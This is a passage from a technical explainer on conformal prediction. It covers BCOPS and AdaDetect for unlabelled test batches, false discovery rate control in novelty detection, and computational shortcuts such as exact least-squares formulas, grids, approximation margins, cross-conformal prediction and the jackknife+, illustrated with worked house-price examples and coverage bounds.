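| Dependence on a random split | Yes | No |
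| Result if the model passes through every point | A usable set | Every possible value, unless the scores are leave-one-out |

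## Scores that also learn from unlabelled test points

The scores in the last two sections learned from the available data and at most one new point. But new cases often arrive in batches, with known features and unknown labels. A batch shows which feature values the method will have to handle, and it may contain cases unlike anything in the training data.

Guan and Tibshirani propose BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), a method for classification with abstention that learns from a batch of unlabelled test points. Suppose the training images show only the digits 0 to 5, but the test images also include 6 to 9. An ordinary classifier assigns every 9 one of the six training labels. BCOPS can return the empty set, meaning that none of those labels fits.

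Let $f_k$ be the density of the features in class $k$, which BCOPS assumes is the same in the training and test data. The test data as a whole have the density

$$f_{\text{test}}(x) = \sum_k \tilde\pi_k f_k(x) + \epsilon\, e(x),$$

where the class proportions $\tilde\pi_k$ may differ from those in the training data, and $e$ is the density of outliers, the points from unseen classes. The coverage target applies to each known class separately: a test point from class $k$ must have $k$ in its set with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

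### The ideal score for a class

Among all sets that meet this target, BCOPS looks for those with the fewest wrong labels on average over the test data. We can solve this for one label at a time by choosing the region of feature space where the set includes $k$. Adding a small area around $x$ to the region raises the coverage of class $k$ in proportion to $f_k(x)$ and the average size of the sets in proportion to $f_{\text{test}}(x)$. We should therefore add the areas with the lowest cost per unit of coverage first and stop at $1-\alpha$. The ideal score is the ratio

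$$s_k(x) = \frac{f_{\text{test}}(x)}{f_k(x)}.$$

Suppose the feature space has four cells of equal size and $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Cell | Share of class $k$ | Share of test points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 0.58 |
| B | 32% | 24% | 0.75 |
| C | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| D | 3% | 1% | 0.33 |

We may leave out up to 5% of class $k$. A rule based only on the density of the class drops D, where the class is rarest, and can then drop nothing more, so 99% of the test points get label $k$. The ratio rule drops C instead, and only 60% of the test points get label $k$.

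We don't know either density, but we don't need to estimate them separately. If we train a classifier to separate $n_k$ points of class $k$ from $N$ test points, its ideal estimate of the probability that a point at $x$ is a test point is

$$\frac{N f_{\text{test}}(x)}{N f_{\text{test}}(x) + n_k f_k(x)}.$$

This rises with the ratio, so it ranks points in the same order. The test points include some from class $k$, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart but does not change the order.

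### BCOPS with each construction

The split version randomly divides the training data and the test data into two halves each. For each class $k$, it trains one classifier on the first halves to separate the class-$k$ training points from the test points, and another on the second halves. To decide whether a test point in the second half gets label $k$, it scores that point with the classifier from the first halves and ranks it against the class-$k$ training points in the second half. For test points in the first half, the two halves swap roles. Every point helps to fit one classifier and takes part in a ranking under the other, but each ranking uses only half of the class-$k$ points.

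In the augmented version, we add one test point $x$ to the $n_k$ training points of one class $k$. We train a classifier to separate this enlarged group from the remaining test points, score all $n_k + 1$ members of the group, and keep label $k$ if the p-value of $x$ is above $\alpha$.

We have to move $x$ from the test points to the class-$k$ points for the same reason that we had to include the new point in the regression fit. Otherwise, a classifier that memorises its training data would classify $x$ as a test point, and $x$ would always look stranger than the class-$k$ points.

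The coverage proof for label $k$ only concerns test points that belong to class $k$. Such a point and the $n_k$ training points from class $k$ are independent draws from the same density $f_k$. If we hold all the other data fixed, these $n_k + 1$ points are exchangeable and the classifier treats them alike, so the rank of the new score is uniform. The other test points can contain any mixture of classes, including unseen ones, without affecting this argument, because they influence only how good the score is.

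Exchangeability within the class can still fail, for example if the test digits come from a different scanner, which changes $f_k$. Mislabelled training points also break it, and *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) examines BCOPS in that situation.

The augmented version needs far more computation than the split version. In Guan and Tibshirani's digit experiment, with six known classes and 10,000 test images, the split version needs $2 \times 6 = 12$ fits. The augmented version would need one fit for each combination of class and test image, or $6 \times 10{,}000 = 60{,}000$. At one second per fit, the split version would take 12 seconds and the augmented version almost 17 hours.

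### What the ratio score gains

Guan and Tibshirani compared BCOPS with two other scores at $\alpha = 0.05$ on simulated data with ten features. The density set uses only $f_k$, and the in-sample ratio compares $f_k$ with the density of the training data. The 1,000 training points came equally from two classes that differ in the first feature. The 1,500 test points were split equally among class 1, class 2 and outliers that look like class 1 except that their second feature is centred at 3 instead of 0.

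| Score | Outliers left unlabelled | Known classes given exactly the right label | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Density set | 46% | 57% | 96% | 97% |
| In-sample ratio | 20% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

The in-sample ratio does badly on outliers because the second feature does not help to tell class 1 from class 2, so a classifier trained on those two classes gains nothing from using it. The density set uses the second feature, but gives it no more weight than the eight uninformative features. It also ignores the contrast between the classes, so many points get both labels. BCOPS uses the second feature because high values of it are common in the test data and rare in class 1. If we knew the densities exactly, the ideal ratio would leave between 85% and 90% of the outliers unlabelled, so the learned score was already close to the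 ideal.

All three methods used sample splitting, so the table compares scores and gives no evidence on whether splitting or augmentation works better. On the digit data, BCOPS was again the best of the three at leaving unseen digits unlabelled, but it did slightly worse than the in-sample ratio on digits 0 to 5.

Coverage does not limit how many outliers receive a label, but Guan and Tibshirani show how to estimate the proportion that do. Suppose 470 of the 1,500 sets in the simulation are empty, and we estimate that the test data contain 500 points from each of the two known classes. If 5% of those points get an empty set, they account for 50 of the empty sets. The other 420 must belong to the 500 outliers, so we estimate that 84% of outliers are unlabelled. To estimate the class sizes, the method assumes that no outliers fall where a known class is densest, which the data cannot confirm.

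### One fit for the whole batch

The augmented version needs a new fit for every test point because each point has to join the class-$k$ group in turn. If we instead treat all the test points alike, we need only one fit. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach in a method called AdaDetect. In novelty detection, we have a reference set of typical points, called inliers, and want to find the test points that come from a different distribution.

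AdaDetect divides the reference set into fitting points and calibration points. It then pools the calibration points with the test points and trains a classifier to separate the fitting points from the pool. A point's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the pool. Novelties occur only in the pool, so they tend to score high.

The fit treats calibration and test points alike, so swapping a calibration point with a test inlier leaves the pool and the classifier unchanged and only exchanges the two points' scores. The scores of the calibration points and test inliers are therefore exchangeable, given the novelties.

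Putting inliers in the pool on purpose may seem wasteful. With $n$ calibration points, $m$ test points and inlier density $f_0$, the density of the pool divided by $f_0$ is

$$\frac{n}{n+m} + \frac{m}{n+m}\cdot\frac{f_{\text{test}}(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

This rises with the BCOPS ratio, so the ideal ranking is unchanged. With limited data, though, the extra inliers make the novelties harder to learn.

The same idea works for prediction sets. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies images, such as those from satellites, that record many wavelengths for each pixel. Classifiers for these images usually take in a patch around each pixel, so the training patches overlap with calibration and test pixels. The paper proves that coverage still holds if each pixel's score stays the same when the calibration and test pixels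 are reordered together. The classifier may see the features of those pixels, but it must not learn from the calibration labels, because the test labels aren't available for it to use in the same way.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

Testing each point at level 0.05 works poorly for a long list of test points. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test points are inliers. About 48 of the inliers will have a p-value of at most 0.05, so even if we also flag all 50 novelties, almost half of the flagged points are false alarms. The false discovery rate is the average share of false alarms among the flagged points, counted as 0 if no points are flagged.

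Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard rule for controlling the false discovery rate in 1995. The rule flags the points with the $k$ smallest p-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which at least $k$ of the $m$ p-values are at or below $\alpha k/m$. With five p-values of 0.02, 0.09, 0.11, 0.5 and 0.8 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the cutoffs for $k = 1, \ldots, 5$ are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20. Three p-values are at or below the third cutoff, and still only three are at or below the fourth and fifth, so we flag three points.

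Their proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values computed from the same calibration points are dependent. With nine calibration points, an inlier scores above all of them with probability 1/10. If one does, the calibration scores are probably low, and a second inlier also scores above all of them with probability 2/11, or 18%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that, with sample splitting, the dependence is positive in a sense that keeps the rule valid. Marandon and colleagues extended this to pooled scores. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, gave the full joint distribution, that of a Pólya urn, in which each inlier that lands in a gap between calibration scores makes the next one more likely to land there.

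There is also a direct proof, which uses the e-values from an earlier section and follows an argument in Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*. Let $A(t)$ be the number of calibration scores that are at least $t$, and $B(t)$ the number of test scores that are. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule flags every test point with a score of at least $T$, where $T$ is the smallest observed score with

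$$\frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1 + A(T)}{B(T)} \le \alpha.$$

The left side estimates the share of false alarms. With 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, the estimate is just under 10% if 4 calibration points and 50 test points reach the threshold.

For each inlier $j$ in the test data, define

$$e_j = \frac{(n+1)\, 1\{S_{n+j} \ge T\}}{1 + A(T)}.$$

The condition on $T$ means that $1/B(T) \le \alpha(n+1)/\big(m(1+A(T))\big)$. Summing this bound over the flagged inliers shows that the share of false alarms is at most $\alpha/m$ times the sum of the $e_j$. We still need to show that each $e_j$ has mean at most 1.

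Let the bag contain the score of $j$ and the $n$ calibration scores. For any $t$ up to the score of $j$, $1 + A(t)$ is the number of scores in the bag that are at least $t$, and $B(t)$ is 1 plus the number of other test points with scores at least $t$. These counts do not depend on which score in the bag belongs to $j$. So the bag and the other test points determine a threshold $T_j$ such that the rule flags $j$ exactly when its score is at least $T_j$, and $T = T_j$ whenever $j$ is flagged. If $r$ scores in the bag are at least $T_j$, the rule flags $j$ with probability $r/(n+1)$, and $e_j = (n+1)/r$ when it does. The average of $e_j$ is therefore 1, or 0 if $r = 0$.

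The false discovery rate is therefore at most $\alpha$ times the share of inliers in the test data. If 90% are inliers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 9%. The proof requires only that the scores be exchangeable, so the bound holds for both split and pooled scores.

### Using the whole reference set

AdaDetect uses the test points to fit the score, but it still splits the reference set. Lee and colleagues avoid the split in two ways. The first fits an outlier detector to all the reference and test points together, without labels for which set each point came from, so every reference point helps both to fit the score and to rank the test points. This takes one fit, and the proof above applies.

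The second way gives every test point its own score. For test point $j$, we can train a classifier to separate the reference points and $j$ from the other test points, which is the augmented version of BCOPS with a single class. This needs at least one fit per test point, and each test point has its own threshold. The proof no longer applies because the test points don't share a common count $B(T)$. Lee and colleagues construct a case where the false discovery rate of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule exceeds its target with these scores, although it stayed within the target in their main simulations.

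The method computes each $e_j$ with point $j$'s own threshold, and the average of $e_j$ for an inlier is still at most 1. It then finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ points have $e_j \ge m/(\alpha k)$, and flags those points. Each flagged inlier adds $1/k$ to the share of false alarms, and $1/k \le \alpha e_j/m$, so the expected share is at most $\alpha$ however dependent the scores are.

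### Comparisons with splitting

Marandon and colleagues compared AdaDetect with the split method of Bates and colleagues on six data sets. Each run used 5,000 inliers, 1,000 of them for calibration, and 1,000 test points, including 100 novelties, at a target of 10%. The split method scores points with an isolation forest fitted to inliers only, while AdaDetect uses a random forest. The table gives the average share of novelties found.

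| Data set | Split, inliers only | AdaDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% |
| MNIST digits | 0% | 3% |

The false discovery rate was at most 10% throughout. The choice of classifier mattered a great deal on the digits. AdaDetect with a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, found 93% of the novelties, while the split method with a similar network found 3%. Both methods split the reference set, so AdaDetect's gains come from learning from the test points.

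Lee and colleagues tested whether not splitting the data helps when there are only 150 reference points in 50 dimensions. The outliers had the same centres as the inliers but a larger spread. Their single-fit method found more outliers than the split method at every signal strength, and AdaDetect found the fewest.

The two studies favour different methods partly because they use different kinds of novelty. Huo, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated both kinds in *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency*. AdaDetect did better than the single-fit method when novelties differed from inliers in their average, and worse when they differed in spread. A larger share of novelties also helped AdaDetect, which learns what they look like, but hurt the single-fit method, whose detector starts to treat them as normal.

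On five real data sets with 400 labelled inliers, 1,000 test points and 50 outliers, neither method found many outliers. AdaDetect found none, and the single-fit method found between 0% and 16%. Ordinary splitting with an inlier-only score found between 0% and 23%, and found more than the single-fit method on three of the five. Huo and colleagues' own method, which also learns from 100 labelled outliers, found between 17% and 99%.

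The size of the calibration set explains part of this. No p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so the Benjamini–Hochberg rule can flag $k$ points only if $1/(n+1) \le \alpha k/m$, which means

$$k \ge \frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

In the experiments of Marandon and colleagues, the rule must flag at least 10 points to flag any, and there are 100 novelties. With 400 calibration points and a 10% target, as in the single-fit method on Huo and colleagues' data, the minimum is 25 points. If the rule flags exactly 25, all of them must score above every calibration point. If AdaDetect keeps half of the 400 points for calibration, the minimum is 50, which is the number of outliers.

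When the calibration set is too small, even a perfect score finds few anomalies. *Beyond Validity* (2026) used 100 test points, 5 of them anomalies. With 100 calibration points, the rule has to flag at least 10 points or none, so it can find anomalies only if several inliers also happen to score very high. According to the paper, no score can find more than 2.6% of the anomalies on average, and a score that separated the two groups perfectly found 2.4%. With 250 calibration points this limit disappears, and three detectors on the Shuttle data found between 72% and 93% of the anomalies. The other 21 combinations of detector and data set still found at most 12%, because their scores did not rank the anomalies high enough.

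## The computing cost of data augmentation, and cross-validation as a compromise

Data augmentation refits the model for every candidate value and every new case. In the earlier example of 1,000 new houses and 100 candidate prices, this would take more than eleven years at an hour per fit, while sample splitting would take one hour. Trying only 100 prices is also an approximation, because a continuous response has infinitely many candidate values. For most models, we cannot carry out the procedure exactly.

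The gap in computing time depends on how efficiently the fits are organised. In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), one full conformal method took roughly ten times as long as fitting a sample-splitting model and predicting with it. It took 2,000 to 4,000 times as long as predicting with a split model that was already fitted, because that step requires almost no computation. Full conformal prediction was also much slower than splitting in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025), and its run times varied more across data sets, but its intervals were more efficient.

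For a few models, exact formulas avoid most of the fits. Some approximations do the same and keep the coverage guarantee. Cross-validation needs only a handful of fits, but its guarantee is weaker.

### The exact shortcut for least squares

When we fit a linear model by least squares, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the responses, with weights that depend only on the features. Let $H_{ij}$ be the weight of response $j$ in the fitted value at point $i$, computed with the new point's features included. If we give the new point the candidate response $y$, the fitted value at point $i$ is

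$$a_i + b_i y, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le n} H_{ij} Y_j, \qquad b_i = H_{i,n+1}.$$

Neither $a_i$ nor $b_i$ depends on $y$, so we compute them once. The residuals are then straight lines in $y$:

$$Y_i - a_i - b_i y \ \text{ for the available points}, \qquad (1 - b_{n+1})\,y - a_{n+1} \ \text{ for the new point.}$$

The p-value counts the available points whose absolute residual is at least as large as the new point's. For point $i$, this comparison can change only where the two absolute residuals are equal:

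$$Y_i - a_i - b_i y = \pm\big((1 - b_{n+1})\,y - a_{n+1}\big).$$

Each sign gives one linear equation, so the comparison changes at no more than two values of $y$. The $n$ points together give at most $2n$ such values. The p-value is constant between neighbouring values, so sorting them and checking each interval, as well as the values themselves, gives the exact prediction set.

In the house example, the line through the eleven houses predicts 269.0 for the new house of 85 m². If we add the new house at a price of $y$, its error is $0.914\,|y - 269.0|$. The error of the 95 m² house is $|38.3 - 0.079\,(y - 269.0)|$. The two are equal at $y = 223.2$ and $y = 307.6$, and between those prices the 95 m² house has the larger error. Each of the other ten houses has an interval of this kind too:

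| House | Its error is at least as large as the new house's for prices from |
|---|---|
| 95 m² | 223.2 to 307.6 |
| 75 m² | 246.3 to 287.6 |
| 105 m² | 250.4 to 290.9 |
| The other eight | intervals that all lie between 252.5 and 287.4 |

At 75% coverage we keep a price if at least three of the eleven houses have errors at least as large as the new house's, so we keep the prices that lie in at least three of these intervals. All eleven intervals contain 269.0, the price at which the new house's error is zero. The set therefore runs from the third-lowest lower end, 250.4, to the third-highest upper end, 287.6. This is the same interval as in the earlier section, but we calculated the weights only once.

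Each comparison gives an interval like this whenever the new point's leverage, $b_{n+1}$, is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the candidate can pull the line towards itself so strongly that some other point's error grows faster than the candidate's, and the set may be unbounded.

The same calculation works for any model whose predictions are linear in the candidate response. Angelopoulos and colleagues list as examples nearest-neighbour regression, several kinds of kernel regression, and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to least squares. Nouretdinov and colleagues derived the formula for the ridge regression case in 2001.

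The lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead, sets some of them to exactly zero. Its predictions are piecewise linear in $y$. As long as the same coefficients stay non-zero and keep their signs, the solution is a linear function of the responses. A new linear piece begins when changing $y$ brings a coefficient in or out. Jing Lei used this in 2019 to trace the predictions over all values of $y$. We can then solve for the crossing points within each piece.

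### Testing a grid of candidates

For other models, we usually test a grid of evenly spaced candidates. If a grid value passes, we also keep everything between it and its two neighbours, because the boundary of the true set could be anywhere in those gaps.

Refitting at a grid of candidate values generally works well, but it has no coverage guarantee. The proof of coverage uses only the refit in which the candidate equals the true response, and we run that refit only if the true response happens to be a grid value. Otherwise, in every refit, the $n$ available points have their real responses and the new point has an artificial one, so the $n + 1$ points are not treated alike.

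Testing only a grid of candidate prices can break the coverage guarantee, as an extreme example shows. Suppose the true prices are never whole numbers, and the score is 1 for a point with a whole-number price and 0 otherwise. This score is permutation-invariant, and the exact prediction set contains every price that is not a whole number, so its coverage is 100%. If we instead test a grid of whole numbers, each candidate is the only point with a score of 1, so its p-value is $1/(n+1)$. With enough data we reject every grid value, and the prediction set is empty.

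The remedy is to round every response to the grid when fitting the model, including those of the available points. For each grid value $y_m$, we fit the model to the $n$ points with rounded responses and the new point with response $y_m$. We then compute its errors on the unrounded responses. We keep the candidates that round to $y_m$ and whose error is at most the usual threshold, the $k$-th smallest error of the available points.

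This procedure is exact full conformal prediction with a slightly different score, one that rounds the responses before fitting. That score is still permutation-invariant, so coverage is at least $1 - \alpha$. All candidates that round to the same grid value lead to the same fit, so a grid of $M$ values covers the whole real line with only $M$ fits. The grid must be fixed in advance.

Suppose we had decided to round the house prices to 200, 250, 300, 350 or 400. With the new house at 250, the refitted line predicts 268.0 and the threshold is 21.4, so among the prices from 225 to 275 we keep those above 246.6. With the new house at 300, the line predicts 272.3 and the threshold is 17.6, so among the prices from 275 to 325 we keep those below 290.0. The other three grid values add no prices to the set. The set runs from 246.6 to 290.0, about 43 wide, compared with 37 for the exact set. A finer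 grid would bring it closer to the exact set but require more fits.

If we assume that the prediction set is an interval, we can also search for its two ends. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) solves an equation numerically for each end, refitting the model once per step. If each step halves the range, ten steps locate an end to within a thousandth of the starting range. If the set has gaps, the search can miss part of it.

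### Approximations with a safety margin

Another approach fits the model once, with an arbitrary value $z$ as the new response, and bounds the resulting error in the scores. If replacing $z$ by a candidate $y$ can change the score of point $i$ by at most $\tau_i$, we raise the score of each available point by $\tau_i$ and lower the candidate's score by its own bound, which favours the candidate as much as the bounds allow. This test keeps every candidate that full conformal prediction would keep, so the resulting set has coverage at least $1 - \alpha$.

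The method is useful only if the margins are small. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, derive margins for kernel regression, a flexible method that predicts from the similarity between data points. The fit must include a ridge penalty with weight $\lambda$, and the loss function must be convex with a slope of at most $\rho$. (This excludes squared error, for which an exact formula exists anyway.) With absolute residuals as scores, the approximate set exceeds the full conformal set in length by at most

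$$\frac{8\rho\kappa}{\lambda(n+1)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest similarity between a point and itself. With $\rho = \kappa = 1$ and 200 points, the excess is at most 0.4 if $\lambda = 0.1$, but the bound is 4 if $\lambda = 0.01$. A weak penalty lets a single response move the model a long way, so the margin has to be wide.

With a smoother loss function, we can get a better approximation by estimating how the model fitted with $z$ would change if the response were $y$, instead of using that model unchanged. The estimate uses an influence function, which is a derivative of the fitted model with respect to the weight of a data point. The margin then only has to cover the error of this estimate, which shrinks like $1/n^2$ for fixed $\lambda$ instead of $1/n$. In experiments with 128 to 1,024 points, where $\lambda$ fell as $n$ grew, doubling the data cut the gap between upper and lower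 approximations of the set by about 37% for the simple version and by more than half for the refined one.

Razafindrakoto and colleagues compared these methods with an even sample split on 200 simulated points, repeated 100 times at a 90% target. All the methods covered about 90%. The split intervals were among the longest and varied most in length. The simplest margin gave intervals of about the same average length, with less variation, but took about twice as long to compute. Margins that adapt to the candidate gave shorter intervals in almost no extra time. The influence-function version gave the shortest intervals and took 1.41 times as long as a single fit to the augmented data. All the methods except the split need one fit for each new case, because the new features enter the fit. An earlier influence-function method for neural networks has no safety margin, so it lacks the same guarantee.

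The savings matter more when each case has several responses, because a grid of 100 values for each of three responses has a million candidates. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels*, extend the margin method to this case. They fit the model without the new point, so one fit works for all new cases, and bound the effect of adding a point with any response. If we know the matrix that describes how the responses vary together, the prediction set is an ellipsoid around the prediction, with a radius equal to a threshold plus a margin. This set has coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$. In simulations with two responses, coverage was mostly at or above the target, apart from random variation over 100 repetitions. The regions were also smaller than those from sample splitting, whether the matrix was known or estimated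 from the same data.

### Amann's formula

Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, drops the margin and relies on large samples instead. In full conformal prediction, the candidate affects both its own score and the threshold. Amann keeps the first effect but ignores the second, computing the threshold once from the $n$ available points alone.

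For least squares this needs no refits. The ninth smallest of the eleven houses' errors from their own line is 18.4. The new house's error is 0.914 times the distance of its price from 269.0, so we keep prices within $18.4/0.914 = 20.1$ of 269.0. The interval runs from 248.9 to 289.2, slightly wider than the exact one. For models without such a formula, if the new point's score falls and then rises as $y$ increases, we can find each end of the interval by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

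The formula no longer treats the new point like the others, so it has no coverage guarantee at any fixed sample size. Amann proves that its coverage is asymptotically as good as full conformal prediction's if the score is stable, meaning that adding one data point changes it by an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. If each point's score comes from a model fitted to the other points, the formula reduces to the classical jackknife, which takes the full model's prediction and adds a margin on each side equal to a quantile of the leave-one-out errors.

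### Cross-conformal prediction

Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk introduced, works for any model and any score. It applies sample splitting several times and pools the comparisons:

1. Divide the $n$ available points into $K$ folds of equal size.
2. For each fold, fit a model to all the points outside it.
3. Use that model to score the points in the fold and the new point with a candidate value $y$.
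4. Count the points, over all folds, whose score is strictly below the candidate's.
5. Keep $y$ if the count is less than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$.

The last step applies the rank rule from the earlier section, except that the new point has $K$ scores, one for each model, and we compare each score only with those of the points in the matching fold. The method needs $K$ fits in total, however many new cases and candidates there are. Every point takes part in the ranking, and with ten folds each model is trained on 90% of the data.

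For absolute residuals, the comparisons again give an interval for each available point. Let $\hat f_{-i}$ be the model fitted without the fold that contains point $i$, and $R_i = |Y_i - \hat f_{-i}(X_i)|$ the error of that model at the point. The candidate beats point $i$ if it lies outside

$$\hat f_{-i}(X_{n+1}) - R_i \quad\text{to}\quad \hat f_{-i}(X_{n+1}) + R_i.$$

With eleven houses and 75% coverage, we therefore keep the prices that lie in at least three of the eleven intervals, as in the least-squares shortcut. The intervals now have different centres, so the set of prices we keep may have gaps.

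### The jackknife+

Barber and colleagues proposed CV+ and its leave-one-out version, the jackknife+. CV+ fills any gaps in the cross-conformal set by returning everything from the third-lowest lower end to the third-highest upper end. In general, it uses the $q$-th lowest lower end and the $q$-th highest upper end, where $q = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, and returns the whole line when $q = 0$. The CV+ interval always contains the cross-conformal set and often equals it.

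In the jackknife+, every fold holds a single point. The straight line fitted without the 95 m² house predicts 265.4 for the new house and misses the 95 m² house by 42.4, so the interval for the 95 m² house runs from 223.0 to 307.7. Doing the same for the other ten houses gives a jackknife+ interval from 248.8 to 288.2. Data augmentation with leave-one-out scores gave 248.5 to 288.2.

The classical jackknife uses the same errors $R_i$ but centres them all on the prediction of the model fitted to every available point. As a result, its coverage can fall to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 0 if its training set has an even number of points and 1 if the number is odd. Suppose every response is 0 and $n$ is odd. Each leave-one-out model predicts 0 and has no error, but the full model predicts 1, so the jackknife interval is the single number 1 and never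 covers. The jackknife+ predicts the new response with the leave-one-out models, so its interval is the single number 0, which always covers. For each available point, it compares the errors on that point and the new point under the same model, which was fitted without either.

The jackknife+ interval need not contain the full model's prediction. For $\alpha$ up to 1/2, it always contains the median of the leave-one-out predictions.

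### Why pooled ranks are not uniform

Each comparison in the jackknife+ is fair, since the new point and point $i$ are exchangeable and the model treats them alike. In sample splitting, this makes the new point's rank uniform because one model scores every point, so the scores form a single list. In cross-conformal prediction, the comparisons come from different models and may not be consistent with any single ranking of the points.

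Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as a tournament. Suppose we have all $N = n + 1$ points, including the new point with its true response. For each pair, we fit a model to the other $N - 2$ points, and the member of the pair with the larger score wins. The new point's games are the comparisons in leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction, and the prediction set misses the true response if the new point wins at least $(1-\alpha)N$ of them.

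A tournament can have cycles. Take five houses of 45, 60, 70, 81 and 96 m², with prices of 170, 200, 210, 230 and 235, and predict each price by that of the nearest house in area among those used for fitting. The games between the three middle houses are:

| Game | First house's error | Second house's error | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m² against 70 m² | 30 (predicted from 45 m²) | 20 (predicted from 81 m²) | 60 m² |
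| 70 m² against 81 m² | 10 (predicted from 60 m²) | 5 (predicted from 96 m²) | 70 m² |
| 81 m² against 60 m² | 20 (predicted from 70 m²) | 10 (predicted from 70 m²) | 81 m² |

No ranking of the three houses agrees with all these results. Leaving out a different pair changes the nearest neighbours and therefore the errors.

Cycles let more points have many wins. Suppose there are 19 available points and the target is 90%, so we miss the true response if the new point wins at least 18 of its 19 games. If the scores formed a single list, at most two of the 20 points could win that many, the largest and the second largest. With a cycle, three points can each beat one of the others and all 17 remaining points, which gives each of them 18 wins. By exchangeability, the new point is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the probability of a miss can be 15% instead of 10%.

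### Where the factor 2 comes from

Three is the most that can happen in this example, and a counting argument gives the limit in general. Suppose $j$ points each win at least $N - q$ games, so that together they win at least $j(N-q)$. They play $j(j-1)/2$ games among themselves, each with at most one winner, and $j(N-j)$ games against the others. Therefore

$$j(N-q) \le \frac{j(j-1)}{2} + j(N-j), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad j \le 2q - 1.$$

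For a single list the limit is $q$. We miss the true response if it wins at least $N - q$ games with $q = \lfloor \alpha N \rfloor$, so for $q \ge 1$ the coverage of the jackknife+ is at least

$$1 - \frac{2q-1}{N} \;>\; 1 - 2\alpha.$$

The new point must be as likely as any other to have a given number of wins. This requires a permutation-invariant model, because some fits in the tournament include the new point and others leave it out.

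The loss disappears at $q = 1$, since only one point can win all its games. With 19 points and a 95% target, the jackknife+ is guaranteed 95% coverage, the same as full conformal inference. With a 90% target, it is guaranteed 85%. As the error level rises, the guarantee of full conformal inference falls in steps of $1/N$, while that of the jackknife+ falls by $1/N$ at the first step and $2/N$ at each later one. Steps of this size matter when there are few points. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026), for example, uses the jackknife+ to estimate what would have happened to one treated unit without the treatment, and has few untreated units for comparison.

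The factor 2 is not an artefact of the proof. For 10 points and a 60% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a tournament in which seven points each win six games, which is enough for a miss. In a single ranked list, only four points can win that many. Barber and colleagues also showed that the jackknife+ can have coverage close to $1 - 2\alpha$ when the model is unstable.

### The guarantee with ten folds

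With larger folds, the tournament argument gives a weaker bound because it does not compare points in the same fold. For small $K$, a different argument gives a tighter bound.

Each fold on its own gives a valid conformal p-value for the new point by sample splitting. Cross-conformal prediction in effect averages these $K$ p-values. An average of valid p-values need not be valid, but twice the average always is. The factor of 2 can be necessary here too. Suppose that two valid p-values both fall between 0 and 0.2 in the same 20% of cases, and that in those cases each is uniform over that range and they always add up to 0.2. Then their average is 0.1 in at least 20% of cases, whereas a valid p-value is 0.1 or less in at most 10% of cases.

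Take $n = 1{,}000$, $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Each fold has 100 points, so its p-value is a count divided by 101, with 1 added to the count for the new point. The ten folds add ten such ones, whereas a single ranking of all the points would add only one. This makes the average p-value slightly too large, so the rule of step 5 excludes a candidate when the average is at most

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\frac{K-1}{K+n} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{9}{1{,}010} \approx 0.108.$$

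The probability of this is at most twice as large, 0.216, so the coverage is at least 78.4%.

The tournament bound for the same case is only 63.8%. With 100 folds of 10 points, the tournament bound is the better one, again at 78.4%. With 1,000 folds of one point, the guarantee is 80%. The better bound is lowest between these extremes, at about 75.8% for 25 folds, but never below $1 - 2\alpha - 2/\sqrt{n}$, or 73.7%. For folds of more than one point, the tournament bound also requires that the $n + 1$ exchangeable points can be extended to a longer exchangeable sequence that fills another fold, which is always possible for independent draws from one distribution.

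These bounds are a poor guide to choosing the number of folds. With two folds, the guarantee is 79.8%, higher than with ten, but each model trains on only half the data. A user who needs proven coverage of 90% can run the jackknife+ with $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives longer intervals than the usual setting.

### Coverage and width in practice

The worst case occurs only when the fitted model changes a lot depending on which point we leave out. If all the fits are nearly the same, the new point has nearly the same score in every comparison, so the comparisons are consistent with a single ranking and the coverage is close to $1 - \alpha$. Amann proves a version of this, showing that full conformal prediction, leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction, the jackknife and the jackknife+ are asymptotically equivalent for stable models. Stability also matters for coverage with the data set held fixed,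 which the next section discusses.

Hatstatt and colleagues compared full conformal prediction with the jackknife+ for least-squares polynomial regression, which engineers use as a fast substitute for slow simulations. They fitted polynomials with 56 terms to 200 points from a standard test function with three inputs, and repeated this 100 times with 1,000 test points each. Both methods met their coverage guarantees. For least squares, both methods can use formulas that avoid most of the refitting. The study used sample splitting only as a reference and gave it a million additional calibration points, far more than a user would have in practice.

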